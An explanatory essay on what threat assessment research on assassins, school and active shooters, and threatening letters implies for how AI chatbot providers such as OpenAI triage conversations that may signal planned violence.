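# What threat assessment practice teaches about AI triage of risky requests

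## What threat assessment is and where AI systems face the same task

Threat assessment means identifying people who may be moving towards violence against a particular target, assessing the danger, and managing the person and the situation to prevent an attack. The US Secret Service developed the approach to prevent assassinations, and police forces, schools and employers have since adapted it. It deals with targeted violence, which Reddy, Borum and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluating Risk for Targeted Violence in Schools*, define by the attacker's choice of a person, group or place beforehand. The *Threat Assessment Glossary* (2019) describes affective violence, by contrast, as an unplanned reaction to a perceived threat in the immediate surroundings, as in a bar fight. Planning targeted violence takes time and tends to leave traces, which gives other people a chance to intervene.

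Companies that run AI chatbots now face a version of this work. Users tell chatbots how much they hate someone, or ask for information that could help in an attack, and the software or the company's staff must decide what the message means and what to do about it. Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in British Columbia have taken the question to court by suing OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

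### Making a threat and posing a threat

An invented chatbot user has just received an eviction notice. Late at night he types, in capitals, that his landlord is a dead man and that he will burn the house down with the landlord inside. A second invented user writes politely over four days. She asks when staff arrive at a county office, which doors they use, whether the guards search bags, and how long a gun purchase takes in her state. She names nobody and expresses no anger.

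The tenant has made a threat because he has expressed an intention to harm, whether or not he means it. The woman has not made a threat, but she may pose one, because her questions could be part of preparing an attack. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) drew this distinction in *Threat Assessment*, their guidance for police. They wrote that some people who make threats go on to pose them, many do not, and some people who pose a threat never make one.

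Fein and colleagues explain that people make threats for many reasons, only some of which involve an intention or the capacity to act. They also warn police against waiting for a threat, since waiting can distract from better evidence, such as signs that a person is choosing among possible targets. Their guidance gives no rates for any of the three groups, so an assessor can learn from it that a threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack, but not how much weight a threat deserves.

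The distinction also doesn't settle either invented case, because an assessor would need to know what else each person has done. If the tenant has also bought petrol and driven past the landlord's house, he both makes and poses a threat. The woman may have taken a job with a security contractor, be writing a novel, or have a hearing at the county office and an unrelated interest in hunting.

### From profiles to behaviour

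A profile, or description of the typical attacker, is a poor way to find attackers in advance. Fein and Vossekuil (1998), in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, called the profile of the assassin a myth because the 83 attackers and near-attackers in a Secret Service study fitted no single description. A larger study would not fix the other problem, which is that the traits many attackers share, such as isolation or resentment, are also common among people who will never attack anyone.

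The field also stopped trying to predict whether a person is dangerous in general. Fein and Vossekuil give the example of a man serving several life sentences for killing bank customers during a robbery. He is dangerous, but he may pose no threat to a governor because he may have no motive or means to attack one. Fein and Vossekuil instead ask whether a person sees an attack on a public figure as a desirable, acceptable or effective way to reach a goal, and whether the person could carry it out. Both can change, so the judgment holds only for a particular target at a particular time.

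Fein and colleagues argue that investigators can instead look for evidence in behaviour, because people who commit targeted violence first consider it, plan it and prepare for it. Investigators can ask whether the person has shown interest in possible targets, communicated with or about them, thought about or attempted harm to anyone, obtained or practised with weapons, or followed or approached a target. They should also look at the events that made violence seem like a way out, and at whether the person's setting permits violence or fails to stop it. For the tenant, the eviction is such an event, and a brother who laughs along with his talk of arson is part of such a setting.

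The assessor then evaluates the evidence in two stages, first looking for conditions and behaviour consistent with an attack, then asking whether the person is moving towards or away from one. A person who violates a court order, makes a will or gives away possessions may have moved closer, while the tenant may have moved away if he finds a new flat. Because the aim is prevention, the work continues with a plan to steer the person away from violence and ends when the assessor judges that the person no longer poses a threat.

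### Three methods of judgment

Psychiatrists and psychologists have a longer history of judging whether patients and prisoners will be violent. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* (Roychowdhury and Adshead, 2014) describes the three methods they use.

Unstructured judgment is an opinion on risk that an assessor forms without a fixed list of factors or a fixed procedure. The assessor may well follow a routine, but it varies between assessors and perhaps between patients. The method is quick and can be tailored to the individual, but nobody else can check how the assessor weighed the evidence. Clinicians, like other professionals, also tend to overlook facts that do not fit the view they already hold.

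An actuarial tool, such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide for offenders with mental disorders, turns scored factors into a risk estimate by a fixed rule, much as an insurer sets a premium. Two assessors who score the factors alike must arrive at the same estimate. The estimate describes how often people in a group with the same score commit violence within a set period. It doesn't show whether a particular man will act tomorrow, or whether he will throw a punch or start a fire. The rule also uses correlations without regard to what explains them. Roychowdhury and Adshead cite a finding that people who had killed a woman reoffended less often than people who had killed a man, so a purely actuarial approach could treat having killed a woman as a sign of lower risk.

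Structured professional judgment requires the assessor to consider set factors but leaves the final rating to the assessor's judgment. One instrument of this kind is the HCR-20, named after its historical, clinical and risk-management scales. A psychologist using it in the tenant's case would first interview him, read police and medical records, and talk to people who know him. She would then rate each factor as absent, partly present or present, following written definitions so that a colleague would be likely to rate it the same way. Next she would judge which factors matter in his case. Heavy drinking might be present but irrelevant if he has only ever been violent when sober. She could also add something missing from the list, such as the date of the eviction.

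In her fourth step, the formulation, she explains how the factors combine to produce the risk and sets out who might come to harm, in what way, how soon and how badly. She might write several scenarios. From these she would rate the risk as low, medium or high and draw up a plan, perhaps help with rehousing and a warning to the landlord. Finally she would give her conclusions to the people who have to act on them. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* (Acklin and Velasquez, 2021) gives a slightly different order, in which the assessor identifies risk factors before gathering information. This matters little, because the assessor uses the list of factors to decide what information to look for.

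The weak point is the step from relevant factors to formulation. Critics cited by Acklin and Velasquez object that the assessor combines the evidence informally at this step, which the structure was supposed to prevent. A defender can answer that the psychologist has at least set out her reasoning where colleagues and the tenant can challenge it. That answer fails if assessors tick off the list and skip the formulation, which Roychowdhury and Adshead call harmful and unethical. Acklin and Velasquez conclude that structured methods appear to be more accurate than unstructured opinion, but that neither of the two structured methods is clearly more accurate than the other.

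Threat assessors were cautious about borrowing these methods. Borum, Fein and colleagues (1999), in a paper also titled *Threat Assessment*, pointed to gaps in what researchers knew about assessing targeted violence. Reddy and colleagues went further and rejected profiling, automated decision-making and guided professional judgment, which is closely related to structured professional judgment, as unsuitable for preventing planned school attacks. They have a point, at least about borrowed lists of factors, because a list is only as good as the research behind it, and studies of violence among psychiatric patients may have little bearing on a pupil who plans to attack a school. The same doubt applies to chatbots, since researchers have had only a few years to learn which features of a conversation, if any, precede an attack.

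### The points of judgment in an AI conversation

*Our commitment to community safety*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, describes how the company handles conversations that may involve violence. The process starts with the model's reply. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, and to answer factual, historical or preventive questions without operational detail. It has also worked on training the model to recognize patterns across long conversations, because a message can look harmless on its own. A visitor might ask any one of the woman's questions, and they resemble reconnaissance only when taken together. Model-side triage is the model's judgment, within a conversation, about how to answer.

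OpenAI announced further measures at the end of October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if it shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless and the account shows no sign of violent intent. This rule removes the need to judge the individual user. It would probably block the woman's questions about guards and bag searches if she were sixteen, but it would also turn away every teenager with an innocent reason to ask.

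Provider review is the company's own detection and human examination of conversations, from automated flagging to in-depth investigation. Software scans what users write and how they behave. OpenAI lists tools that include classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, since the software may pick up a signal without capturing intent. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. Constantin reported that OpenAI may also temporarily pause an account if ChatGPT has ended several of the user's chats over violence.

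OpenAI reserves the investigation for a limited number of cases that show indicators of serious real-world harm. At this stage, staff assess the overall level of risk using what the company calls "structured criteria". OpenAI does not list the criteria or explain how staff combine them, so an outsider cannot tell whether the procedure is closer to an actuarial tool or to structured professional judgment.

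The last step is referral, which means passing information about a user to police or another outside body. OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Its *Helping people when they need it most* described a similar test in August 2025, with a threshold of an imminent threat of serious physical harm. In the 2026 account, OpenAI adds that its criteria are flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. OpenAI has in effect accepted the third of the 1995 statements, that some people who pose a threat never make a threat.

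At each of these points, there is less evidence than a threat assessor would want. An investigator can question the person, read records and talk to relatives. ChatGPT has little beyond what the user types. OpenAI's reviewers can see the wider conversation and the pattern of behaviour on the account, but the company does not say that they interview the user. People follow targets and practise with weapons offline, so the company will usually learn of this only if the user mentions it.

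The model has one advantage over the reviewers because it can ask the woman why she wants to know. Fein and colleagues see an interview as a chance to gather information and encourage change, but they warn that it can also strengthen a person's interest in a target or push a desperate person to act sooner. A chatbot's question or refusal could presumably help or do harm too.

### Measures of accuracy

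A test for dangerous users can miss an attacker or flag someone harmless, and researchers use several terms to describe how often each happens. The base rate is the share of a population that has the property the test looks for. For a chatbot company, that might be the share of users who are preparing an attack. Roychowdhury and Adshead note that in psychiatry, base rates of violence are often unknown, are low, and differ between types of violence.

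Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. A filter that reacted only to angry words would flag the tenant but not the woman. If he is harmless, flagging him lowers the filter's specificity, and if she is planning an attack, failing to flag her lowers its sensitivity.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases. It matters most to a reviewer who opens a flagged conversation and wants to know how likely the user is to be dangerous. It depends heavily on the base rate, so a filter with the same sensitivity and specificity can be useful in a secure hospital but produce mostly false alarms among the general public.

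AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a tool ranks a random true case above a random non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the base rate, which helps researchers compare tools across populations. For the same reason, a company cannot tell from a good AUC alone how many of its flags will be false alarms.

The two kinds of error also affect different people. Roychowdhury and Adshead observe that a missed case becomes visible and leads to an investigation of the professionals, whereas a false alarm harms the patient. A company that fears the next lawsuit has a similar reason to flag too many users rather than too few.

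## Studies of people who attacked

Much of what threat assessors know about the weeks before an attack comes from studies of people who have attacked. Researchers read the police files and record what each attacker said and did beforehand. These studies can show how many attackers revealed their plans, but not how many of the people who talk about an attack will carry one out, which is what someone reviewing a flagged conversation needs to know.

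### Attacks on public figures

The Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project studied the 83 attackers and near-attackers who fitted no single profile. Fein and Vossekuil tried to include everyone who had attacked a prominent public figure in the United States, or come close, between 1949 and 1996. Presidents were the targets in 25 of the 74 incidents, and the other targets included film stars, members of Congress and federal judges. The researchers gathered all the criminal, court, social-service and mental-health records they could get and interviewed 24 of the 83. They asked prisoners how they had chosen their targets and prepared, according to KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011).

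None of the 43 people who went through with an attack had directly threatened the target beforehand. Of all 83, fewer than a tenth had made a direct threat to the target or to the police. But two-thirds had said or written something suggesting they were considering an attack. Some told relatives, friends or colleagues, while others wrote in journals or diaries. Strictly, only telling someone else counts as leakage, so the rate of leakage may have been lower than two-thirds. The difference matters for chatbots because a user might treat one as a friend or as a diary.

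The attacks were almost never impulsive. The idea grew over weeks, months or years, and most of the 83 people took several practical steps, such as finding out where the target would be, getting a weapon or studying the security. Reason's *Just Your Typical Would-Be Assassin* reports that fewer than a quarter made escape plans and more than a third wished or expected to die. Some considered more than one target. Several who wanted fame thought about governors or members of Congress before settling on the president or vice president, because they expected more attention. A conversation from the planning period may therefore name someone other than the eventual target, or show no hostility at all. One would-be attacker said he would have voted for the politician he was accused of trying to kill.

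*Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts*, by Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues, uses the case of Sara Jane Moore to show how a profile fails. In 1975, the accepted profile of a presidential assassin was a slight, foreign-born man aged 20 to 40 who was unemployed, delusional and a loner. Moore, who shot at President Ford that year, was a stocky American accountant in her mid-forties with a job, a son and no history of delusions.

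The low number of direct threats among attackers may partly reflect how seriously the Secret Service takes threats. Fein and Vossekuil point out that a prompt response may have stopped many people who made threats from acting. Those people are missing from the study because they never got near a target. A chatbot company that ignored threats because of this finding would be dropping the kind of response that may have helped produce it.

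Motives may also change over time. Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015* summarises an attempt to update the project with 56 later attacks, using public information. The researchers found almost no desire for fame among the 58 attackers, although fame had been one of the eight main motives in the original study. An assessor trained on the older cases might have spent years looking for a motive that had largely disappeared.

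### Attacks at schools and in public places

After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, the Secret Service and the US Department of Education applied the same approach to schools. Their Safe School Initiative (2002) covered 37 attacks between 1974 and 2000. It found that pupils rarely attacked on impulse, and that other people knew about the idea or the plan before most attacks. Most attackers had not threatened their targets directly, and most had no history of violence or crime. *Protecting America's Schools* (2020), a Secret Service report on a later set of attacks, restates these findings.

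The later study covers 41 attacks between 2008 and 2017 by current or recent pupils. Researchers obtained investigative files for 36 of them and found enough information to analyse the behaviour of 35 attackers. Of these, 27 (77%) had threatened their targets or shared an intention to attack. This figure combines threats with leakage, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for assassins. But about nine in ten of the attackers who had picked specific targets had made a threat of some kind. The rule of thumb that attackers seldom make threats would therefore be poor advice for a head teacher, even if it might suit a president's bodyguards.

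One of the attackers was a 15-year-old girl. The night before she shot a classmate, she texted a friend that she wanted to kill herself because of the pain another girl was causing her. In the morning, she texted a friend at another school that she was going to shoot someone and go to jail. Within an hour of the shooting, she showed a classmate her gun. The first text alone would have looked like a suicidal crisis, since she made her plan to hurt someone else explicit only the next day.

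The Secret Service found that 31 of these 35 pupils had made worrying remarks in person, 20 had sent electronic messages to particular people, and 17 had posted something online for a group or the public. In 23 cases, at least one person saw a threat, a weapon or other plainly prohibited behaviour and did not report it. Schools referred only four of the attackers to a threat assessment team, each time after someone reported a direct threat. In one of these cases, 15 pupils had reported threats on a school bus. The team interviewed the boy, his family, classmates and teachers, but rated him a low risk.

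The Secret Service has also studied 173 mass attacks in public places from 2016 to 2020, as announced in its *New Secret Service Research Examines for the First Time Five Years*. SDM's *U.S. Secret Services National Threat Assessment Center Releases Report* (2023) gives the number of attackers as 180. In May 2026, staff at the service's threat assessment centre discussed their research with Rivera, Markoff and colleagues (2026) for *How Secret Service National Threat Assessment Center research helps prevent targeted violence*. They said the pressures on people who plan attacks include job loss, divorce, substance abuse, mental health problems and bullying. The investigators also said that most alarming communication still happens in person. This limits what a company can learn by reading messages, even now that many people talk to chatbots every day.

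### The FBI's study of active shooters

*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, an FBI report by Silver, Simons and Craun (2018), examined a more mixed group of 63 people who had opened fire in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Their average age was about 38, and only eight were under 18. Two researchers read each investigative file and independently answered 104 questions about the shooter. They then met a third, who had also read the file, to settle disagreements. If the file did not support an answer, they left the question unanswered.

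They found leakage in 35 of the 63 cases (56%). It was more common among shooters under 18 (seven of eight) than among adults (28 of 55). The researchers counted hints and boasts as well as plain statements, and the remarks weren't always about the people the shooter later attacked. One man told a petrol station clerk about killing "a family". No bystander reported the leakage to the police.

Direct threats were much more common among the shooters in the FBI study than among the assassins. Forty of the shooters had a particular person or group in mind, and 22 of those had threatened or confronted the target. The gap is partly due to the FBI's definition, which counted an intimidating confrontation as a threat even if the shooter said nothing about violence. It is probably also because many of these shooters had grievances against people they knew. The tenant who rages about his landlord resembles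 them more than he resembles a man stalking a president. That doesn't make him likely to attack, but an assessor shouldn't be reassured about him by the lack of threats in the assassination study.

Nearly all of these threats happened in person. Only three of the 22 shooters had threatened their target in writing or electronically, so software that scanned every message they sent to their targets would have found no threats from the other 19. By the FBI's definitions, the tenant who messaged the chatbot has not threatened his landlord, because the landlord never received the message. At most, the message is leakage, and only if a chatbot counts as a third party.

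The findings on planning are relevant to the woman who asks about the county office. Of the 34 shooters whose planning time Silver and colleagues could establish, 26 had planned for a week or longer. Yet they found only nine of all 63 shooters who had watched or approached the target beforehand, and only six who had researched the site. They suspect that most shooters had no need to, since 46 of the 63 already had a connection with the place, often as an employee or a pupil. Shooters with no connection were more likely to do both. Questions about doors and guards would therefore come mainly from outsiders, and a disgruntled employee of the county office could plan an attack without asking a chatbot about either.

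### Warning behaviours and the TRAP-18

Lists of isolated facts about attackers are hard to use, so the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and three colleagues grouped the facts into eight warning behaviours, which are patterns of conduct that suggest rising risk. The patterns are meant to capture change over days or weeks, unlike fixed characteristics such as age or a criminal record. Silver and colleagues cite this typology when they discuss leakage.

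| Warning behaviour | What it means | What a chat transcript could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack | Questions about a target, a site or weapons, but not the purchases or visits themselves |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause, usually as work and relationships deteriorate | The same person or grievance returning across many conversations |
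| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or as a successor to earlier attackers | Admiration for attackers, or a wish to be like them |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, apart from the planned attack, that tests the person's ability to be violent | Nothing, unless the user describes it |
| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target | A rise in related messages, if the activity involves the chatbot at all |
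| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intention to attack | A statement of intention to the chatbot, or an account of having told someone else |
| Last resort | Desperation or urgency that leaves violence as the only option in the person's mind | Statements that time has run out or that nothing else will work |
| Directly communicated threat | A threat made to the target or to the police | A draft of the threat, but usually not whether the user sent it |

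Fixation and last resort are probably the easiest to see in a transcript, because they consist largely of what people say and how often they say it. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to end a conversation when it sees certain signs, including fixation on violence. But a novelist or a frightened stalking victim may return to the same violent subject every evening. An assessor would normally distinguish them from someone with a dangerous fixation by looking at the rest of their lives, such as whether they have stopped going to work, and a chat may show little of that.

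Pathway behaviour is the warning behaviour closest to an attack, but much of it happens offline. A chatbot that retains earlier conversations can more easily detect fixation and energy burst, because both involve change over time. Those conversations are no longer available for comparison if the user opens a new account or moves to another company's product.

Meloy later built the TRAP-18 (Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol) on these eight warning behaviours to assess people who may commit terrorist attacks alone. He added ten longer-term characteristics, including a personal grievance joined to moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, dependence on an online community, failure at work and mental disorder. The TRAP-18 is a form of structured professional judgment. A case with even one warning behaviour needs active management, while a case with only longer-term characteristics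 needs monitoring.

That ordering would be hard to apply to a chatbot. A threat assessor uses the TRAP-18 on someone who has already caused concern and can gather records about that person. A company that used it on every user would have to leave many items blank and would find apparent leakage and fixation in fiction, dark jokes and arguments about the news.

### Selection and hindsight

All of these studies start with people who had attacked, which limits how an assessor can use their percentages. For example, classmates had bullied 80% of the school attackers, but the U.S. Secret Service notes that between a quarter and a third of American pupils say they have experienced bullying, so it is a weaker warning sign than it seems from the 80% alone.

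Silver and colleagues make few comparisons with the general population, but one of them shows a large difference in suicidal thoughts. They found suicidal thoughts or behaviour within a year of the attack in 21 of the 63 shooters, or a third. In a national survey for 2015, 4% of adults had seriously thought about suicide. But 4% of American adults is roughly ten million people, nearly all of whom need help for their own sake and pose no danger to anyone else. A chatbot should take suicidal messages seriously for that reason, however much or little they help in assessing the risk of violence.

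The same problem affects leakage, which is usually treated as a better sign. A rate of 56% among shooters would mean a great deal only if very few other people talked about killing. Axios' *Secret Service threat cases soar 40%* (2026) reports that the service had investigated about 10,000 threat cases by roughly the middle of that year. The assassination study found 83 attackers and near-attackers in nearly half a century. The two counts cover different things, but they suggest that attackers make up a very small part of an investigator's caseload.

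Hindsight can inflate the figures. After a shooting, investigators ask everyone who knew the attacker what they noticed, and a remark that once seemed like a bad joke now looks like a warning. Silver and colleagues tried to guard against this by requiring documentary evidence that someone had felt more than minimal unease about safety. They also concede that a colleague who noticed the shooter quarrelling with a supervisor might have had no reason to act at the time. Nobody examines the lives of harmless employees in the same detail to see how often such quarrels occur.

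On the other hand, the FBI's finding that 21% of the shooters had studied earlier attacks may be too low, because missing records left it unable to tell in 46% of cases. Its choice of cases also distorts the results. The FBI selected the 63 shootings from a larger set of 160, keeping only those with enough background material and excluding attacks that looked spontaneous. The selected shootings killed more people on average than the 97 left out, and more often ended in the shooter's suicide. Excluding apparently spontaneous attacks also makes it less surprising that every shooter in the study had planned to some extent.

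The studies with published figures cover attacks no later than 2020, before ChatGPT was released in 2022. They can show which behaviour preceded attacks, but not how often attackers confide in a chatbot. Attackers might confide in a chatbot more often than in friends, since it is available at night and seems private, or less often if they expect the company to be reading.

### Averted plots and comparison groups

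Studying plots that someone stopped in time is a partial remedy, because it adds people who planned an attack but never carried it out. The COPS Office's *Averted School Violence 2021 Analysis Update* (2022) compares 120 newer cases with 51 earlier ones from a national database. An earlier report from the same project compared averted attacks with a similar number of completed ones. That kind of comparison can help show why some plots fail, for instance whether plotters who tell more people are more likely to be caught.

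But studies of averted plots also have a selection problem. Lina Alathari, who heads the Secret Service's threat assessment centre, told Rivera and colleagues that someone had come forward with information in every averted school attack the centre studied. This is good evidence that reports can stop attacks, but weak evidence that plotters always give themselves away, because a plot that nobody noticed and the plotter abandoned would not be in the records. Some of the averted attacks might also never have happened even without intervention, and researchers can't be sure which.

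*Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence* (Clemmow, Gill and colleagues, 2020) compared lone-actor terrorists with mass murderers. Comparing kinds of attacker can help an assessor decide whether the two groups need separate methods, but it can't show which features distinguish either group from people who never attack, because both groups consist only of attackers.

A small German study by Meloy and colleagues compared school shooters with other pupils who had caused concern, which is closer to what an assessor needs. Five warning behaviours were more common among the shooters: pathway, fixation, identification, novel aggression and last resort. This supports the warning behaviours better than case histories do, because the other pupils had alarmed people too. However, the study included so few shooters that one or two more cases could change the result, and a German school is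 very different from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

Silver and colleagues asked for the same kind of research. They warned readers not to use their findings as a checklist or treat the behaviours as predictors of violence. They suggested comparing shooters with people whose plots had failed, and with people who had behaved in alarming ways but never meant to attack. A chatbot company sees far more of that last group than the FBI does, and could learn how often their conversations contain the same signs.

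## Studies that follow people who made threats

Someone reviewing a flagged conversation has already seen the threat and needs to know what usually comes next. Some studies start at the same point, with a threat or a worrying letter, and track what the person did afterwards. Some of these count later convictions for violence. Attacks on public figures are too rare for that, so studies of people who write to them usually count approaches, meaning unwanted attempts to get physically near the public figure.

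### Threats to kill

*Threats to kill* (Warren, Mullen and colleagues, 2007) followed 613 people convicted in the Australian state of Victoria in 1993 and 1994 of threatening to kill someone. Over the next ten years, 44% of them were convicted of further violence. Nineteen committed a homicide, and another eight were convicted of attempted murder. The researchers put the homicide rate at more than 100 times what chance would produce. They cite an older study by MacDonald that found a similar rate. Of 100 psychiatric patients referred after threatening to kill, three had killed someone within five years.

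Only five of the 613 killed the person they had threatened. In 85 cases (14%), the original victim later suffered an assault, stalking or another death threat. The threat was therefore a better sign of violence in general than of an attack on that victim.

These people are not typical of everyone who says "I'll kill you". A victim had to be frightened enough to report the threat, the police had to bring a charge, and a court had to convict. Surveys in several countries suggest that only about 30% of people who receive a frightening threat tell the police. In 369 of the 613 cases, the threat was a fairly minor part of other offending. Many of those offenders might have been violent again anyway, and Warren and colleagues do not compare them with similar offenders who made no threat.

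The study's best evidence against this objection comes from 207 people whose threat was the main or only charge and who were not sent to prison. A third of them were later convicted of violence, and five committed a homicide. So the high figures don't come only from people who were already committing worse crimes. But the threats in the study had reached and frightened the victim. The tenant's message to the chatbot did neither, and he could not have been convicted for it in Victoria, where the offence required the victim to feel fear.

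Among people who stayed out of prison, those with earlier convictions were less likely to be violent later. This is hard to explain, since a criminal record usually predicts more violence. Warren and colleagues conclude that a clean record should not reassure a clinician who is assessing a threat. That seems reasonable, but treating a clean record as a danger sign would need support from other studies.

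### Letters to Congress and to celebrities

The best-known evidence against taking threats at face value is *Threatening and Otherwise Inappropriate Letters to Members of the United States Congress* (Dietz, Matthews and colleagues, 1991). It compared 43 letter writers who had tried to meet a member of Congress with 43 who had not. Twenty of the 86 had threatened assassination. People who made threats were less likely to seek an encounter, whatever the type of threat or the harm threatened. Dietz and Martell's 1989 report for the National Institute of Justice gives the detailed figures, and those for 214 people who wrote to Hollywood celebrities. In the table, the first percentage in each pair is for writers who approached and the second is for writers who did not.

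| Feature of the letters | Members of Congress | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Any threat | 33% and 84% | No significant difference |
| Hate mail | 37% and 79% | 13% and 26% |
| Obscene letters | 2% and 26% | 1% and 8% |
| Polite tone | 81% and 41% | No significant difference |
| Wish to meet in person | 30% and 7% | 54% and 26% |
| Telephone calls as well as letters | 23% and 2% | 14% and 5% |

Many of the people who approached members of Congress believed that someone was persecuting them and hoped the politician would help, so they had good reason to be polite. Writers who saw the politician as an enemy were more likely to stay away.

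Everyone in the sample had written something strange enough to end up in police files, and most had delusions, so the study isn't evidence that polite letters are dangerous in general. It didn't cover ordinary constituents who write politely to ask for a meeting. It also can't show how likely a threatener was to turn up, because the researchers chose the sample so that half had approached. The true share who approached was about 12% among the people in the celebrity files.

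The study also had no fixed follow-up period. Dietz and Martell worked backwards from old files, and congressional staff had kept the letters so unevenly that the share of approachers who wrote before their first visit could be anywhere from 23% to 88%. Some letters may therefore describe an approach that had already happened.

As in the study of assassins, a police response may have stopped some of the people who made threats. Dietz and Martell found too few records of interventions to measure how often this happened.

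They also tried to turn the differences into scoring scales. Their best scale for letters to politicians classified 83% of those writers correctly, but only 55% of people who wrote to celebrities, compared with 50% for guessing. A company that used such a scale on chatbot users would be applying it to people who differ much more from the group it was built on.

Mind Hacks' *Serious threats distinguished by style over substance* (2008) summarises a comparison of 301 letter cases and 99 email cases involving Congress. The letter writers were more likely than the emailers to follow up with a threatening approach and to have a serious criminal history. One possible reason is that a letter takes more effort than an email, and typing a sentence to a chatbot takes less effort than either.

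### Approach and attack

Most people who approach a public figure do not attack. In *Abnormal Attentions Toward The British Royal Family*, James, Meloy and colleagues (2010) separated different kinds of approach, using 275 cases drawn from 5,702 police files covering 1988 to 2003. Of the 275 people, 132 had written, telephoned or otherwise communicated. Of those 132, 53 did nothing more, 53 approached without trying to get past security, and 26 got past it or tried to.

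Threatening language appeared in the messages of 15% of the people who only communicated, 2% of those who made a simple approach, and 23% of those who tried to breach security. Anger followed the same pattern, at 32%, 9% and 35%. The last group had only 26 people, so the difference between 15% and 23% could easily be chance, but it is still enough reason for a guard to doubt that a threatening letter is a good sign.

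A much larger set of Congress cases points the same way. *Threats to public figures and association with approach* (James, Farnham and colleagues, 2022) reviews a study of 4,387 cases, in which 986 people approached. Overall, approachers were less likely than the others to have made a threat, but counting only approaches hides a difference among them. Of those whose approach involved a weapon, an assault or an attempted assault, 42% had threatened beforehand, compared with 21.5% of all approachers.

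Attackers may also differ from approachers in what they want. In *Attacks on the British Royal Family*, James, Mullen and colleagues (2008) studied 23 attacks and found evidence of psychotic illness in 11 of the attackers. Psychosis was also common among approachers. But in the 2010 study, James and colleagues note that attackers tended to be fixated on a cause, whereas approachers were mainly interested in the royal person and an imagined relationship with them. A list of signs based on approachers could therefore work well for finding people who want a relationship with a royal but badly for finding potential attackers.

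### Hunters and howlers

The US Marshals Service protects federal judges and has to decide which threats against them are serious. *Judging Threats*, an article on judicial security, describes how the service's researchers examined more than 3,000 threats received since 1980 and their outcomes. They found that the people who make threats are not always the most dangerous. Frederick Calhoun of the Marshals Service called people who make noise "howlers" and people who go on to act "hunters."

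The names can mislead because they suggest that threatening and attacking are done by two separate kinds of people. Some people do both, as the five victims in Victoria show. An assessor also can't tell from a message alone which kind of person sent it. In their 2022 review, James and colleagues point out that Calhoun's data did not include worrying letters without threats. The data therefore can't show whether judges have less to fear from threateners than from other people who write disturbing letters. The same review cites research in Ontario on people who had threatened or harassed justice officials. Those who had made threats were more likely than the others to commit another violent offence within two years.

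This may be partly because people who threaten judges, unlike those who threaten film stars, have often met their target. *Violence Toward Judicial Officials* (Calhoun, 2001) argues that threats and assaults against judges tend to arise from anger or disappointment over a particular case, and that the case creates a personal relationship between the judge and the assailant. For example, a man who lost custody of his children in court has a specific reason to be angry at the judge who ruled against him.

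### Relationship and motive

Most people in the Victorian study had threatened someone they knew. About 38% had threatened a partner or relative and 36% an acquaintance or colleague, while 6% had threatened a stranger. Only one person had threatened a public figure. This probably helps explain why Warren and colleagues found so much violence after threats while Dietz and colleagues found fewer approaches, but the two studies also counted different outcomes.

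Studies of stalking give more direct evidence. James and colleagues cite one in which explicit threats were associated with violence among rejected stalkers, most of whom are pursuing a former partner. In interviews with 187 people stalked by former partners, verbal threats also correlated with later violence. Warren and colleagues describe the stalking research as contradictory, though on balance it supports a connection. Threats from strangers can also be linked to action. In a study of 271 people who stalked celebrities, those who threatened physical violence were more likely to approach them.

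A threat is a stronger sign of danger between people who know each other, partly because the person making it can reach the target more easily. A former husband may know when his ex-wife leaves work and which of her windows doesn't lock, while a stranger who writes to a film star may never get past the gate. A threat between partners may also be part of a long quarrel that has already turned violent. The stranger may have had no contact with the star apart from the letter, and may have wanted only to send it.

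Whether someone approaches the target is also a poor measure of danger when the two know each other. A father who shares custody approaches his former wife every weekend, and a tenant may meet his landlord on the stairs. The figures from Congress are therefore not very reassuring about the tenant, who has a grievance against a man he can easily reach.

Motive matters even when the target is a stranger. In 2022, James and colleagues tested this on 126 cases from a company that assesses threats to celebrities, wealthy individuals and corporate staff. They recorded information as each case developed and left out anyone who had approached before communicating, which avoids the older studies' timing problem. Across all 126 cases, threats were about equally common among people who approached (75%) and those who did not (79%).

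That result hid two opposite patterns. Among 51 people with a grievance, 9 of the 14 who approached had threatened physical violence, compared with 11 of the 37 who stayed away. Among 42 people seeking a relationship, 3 of the 20 who approached had threatened violence, compared with 9 of the 22 who didn't. This second difference could be due to chance. Threats spoil a person's chances of love or friendship, but someone who wants revenge has less to lose by making them. The numbers are small, and the researchers tested many associations without correcting for the false positives this produces. By their own standard, even the finding on violent threats among aggrieved people needs caution.

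### Tone, wording and persistence

The same study is one of the few that tested the details of a threat. Among people with a grievance, those who used abusive language were more likely to approach, as were those who said clearly what they would do. Of the 14 who approached, 13 had described a definite future action, compared with 19 of the 37 who didn't approach. In the letters to Congress, however, hate mail was linked to a lower chance of approach, so anger can't be scored the same way everywhere.

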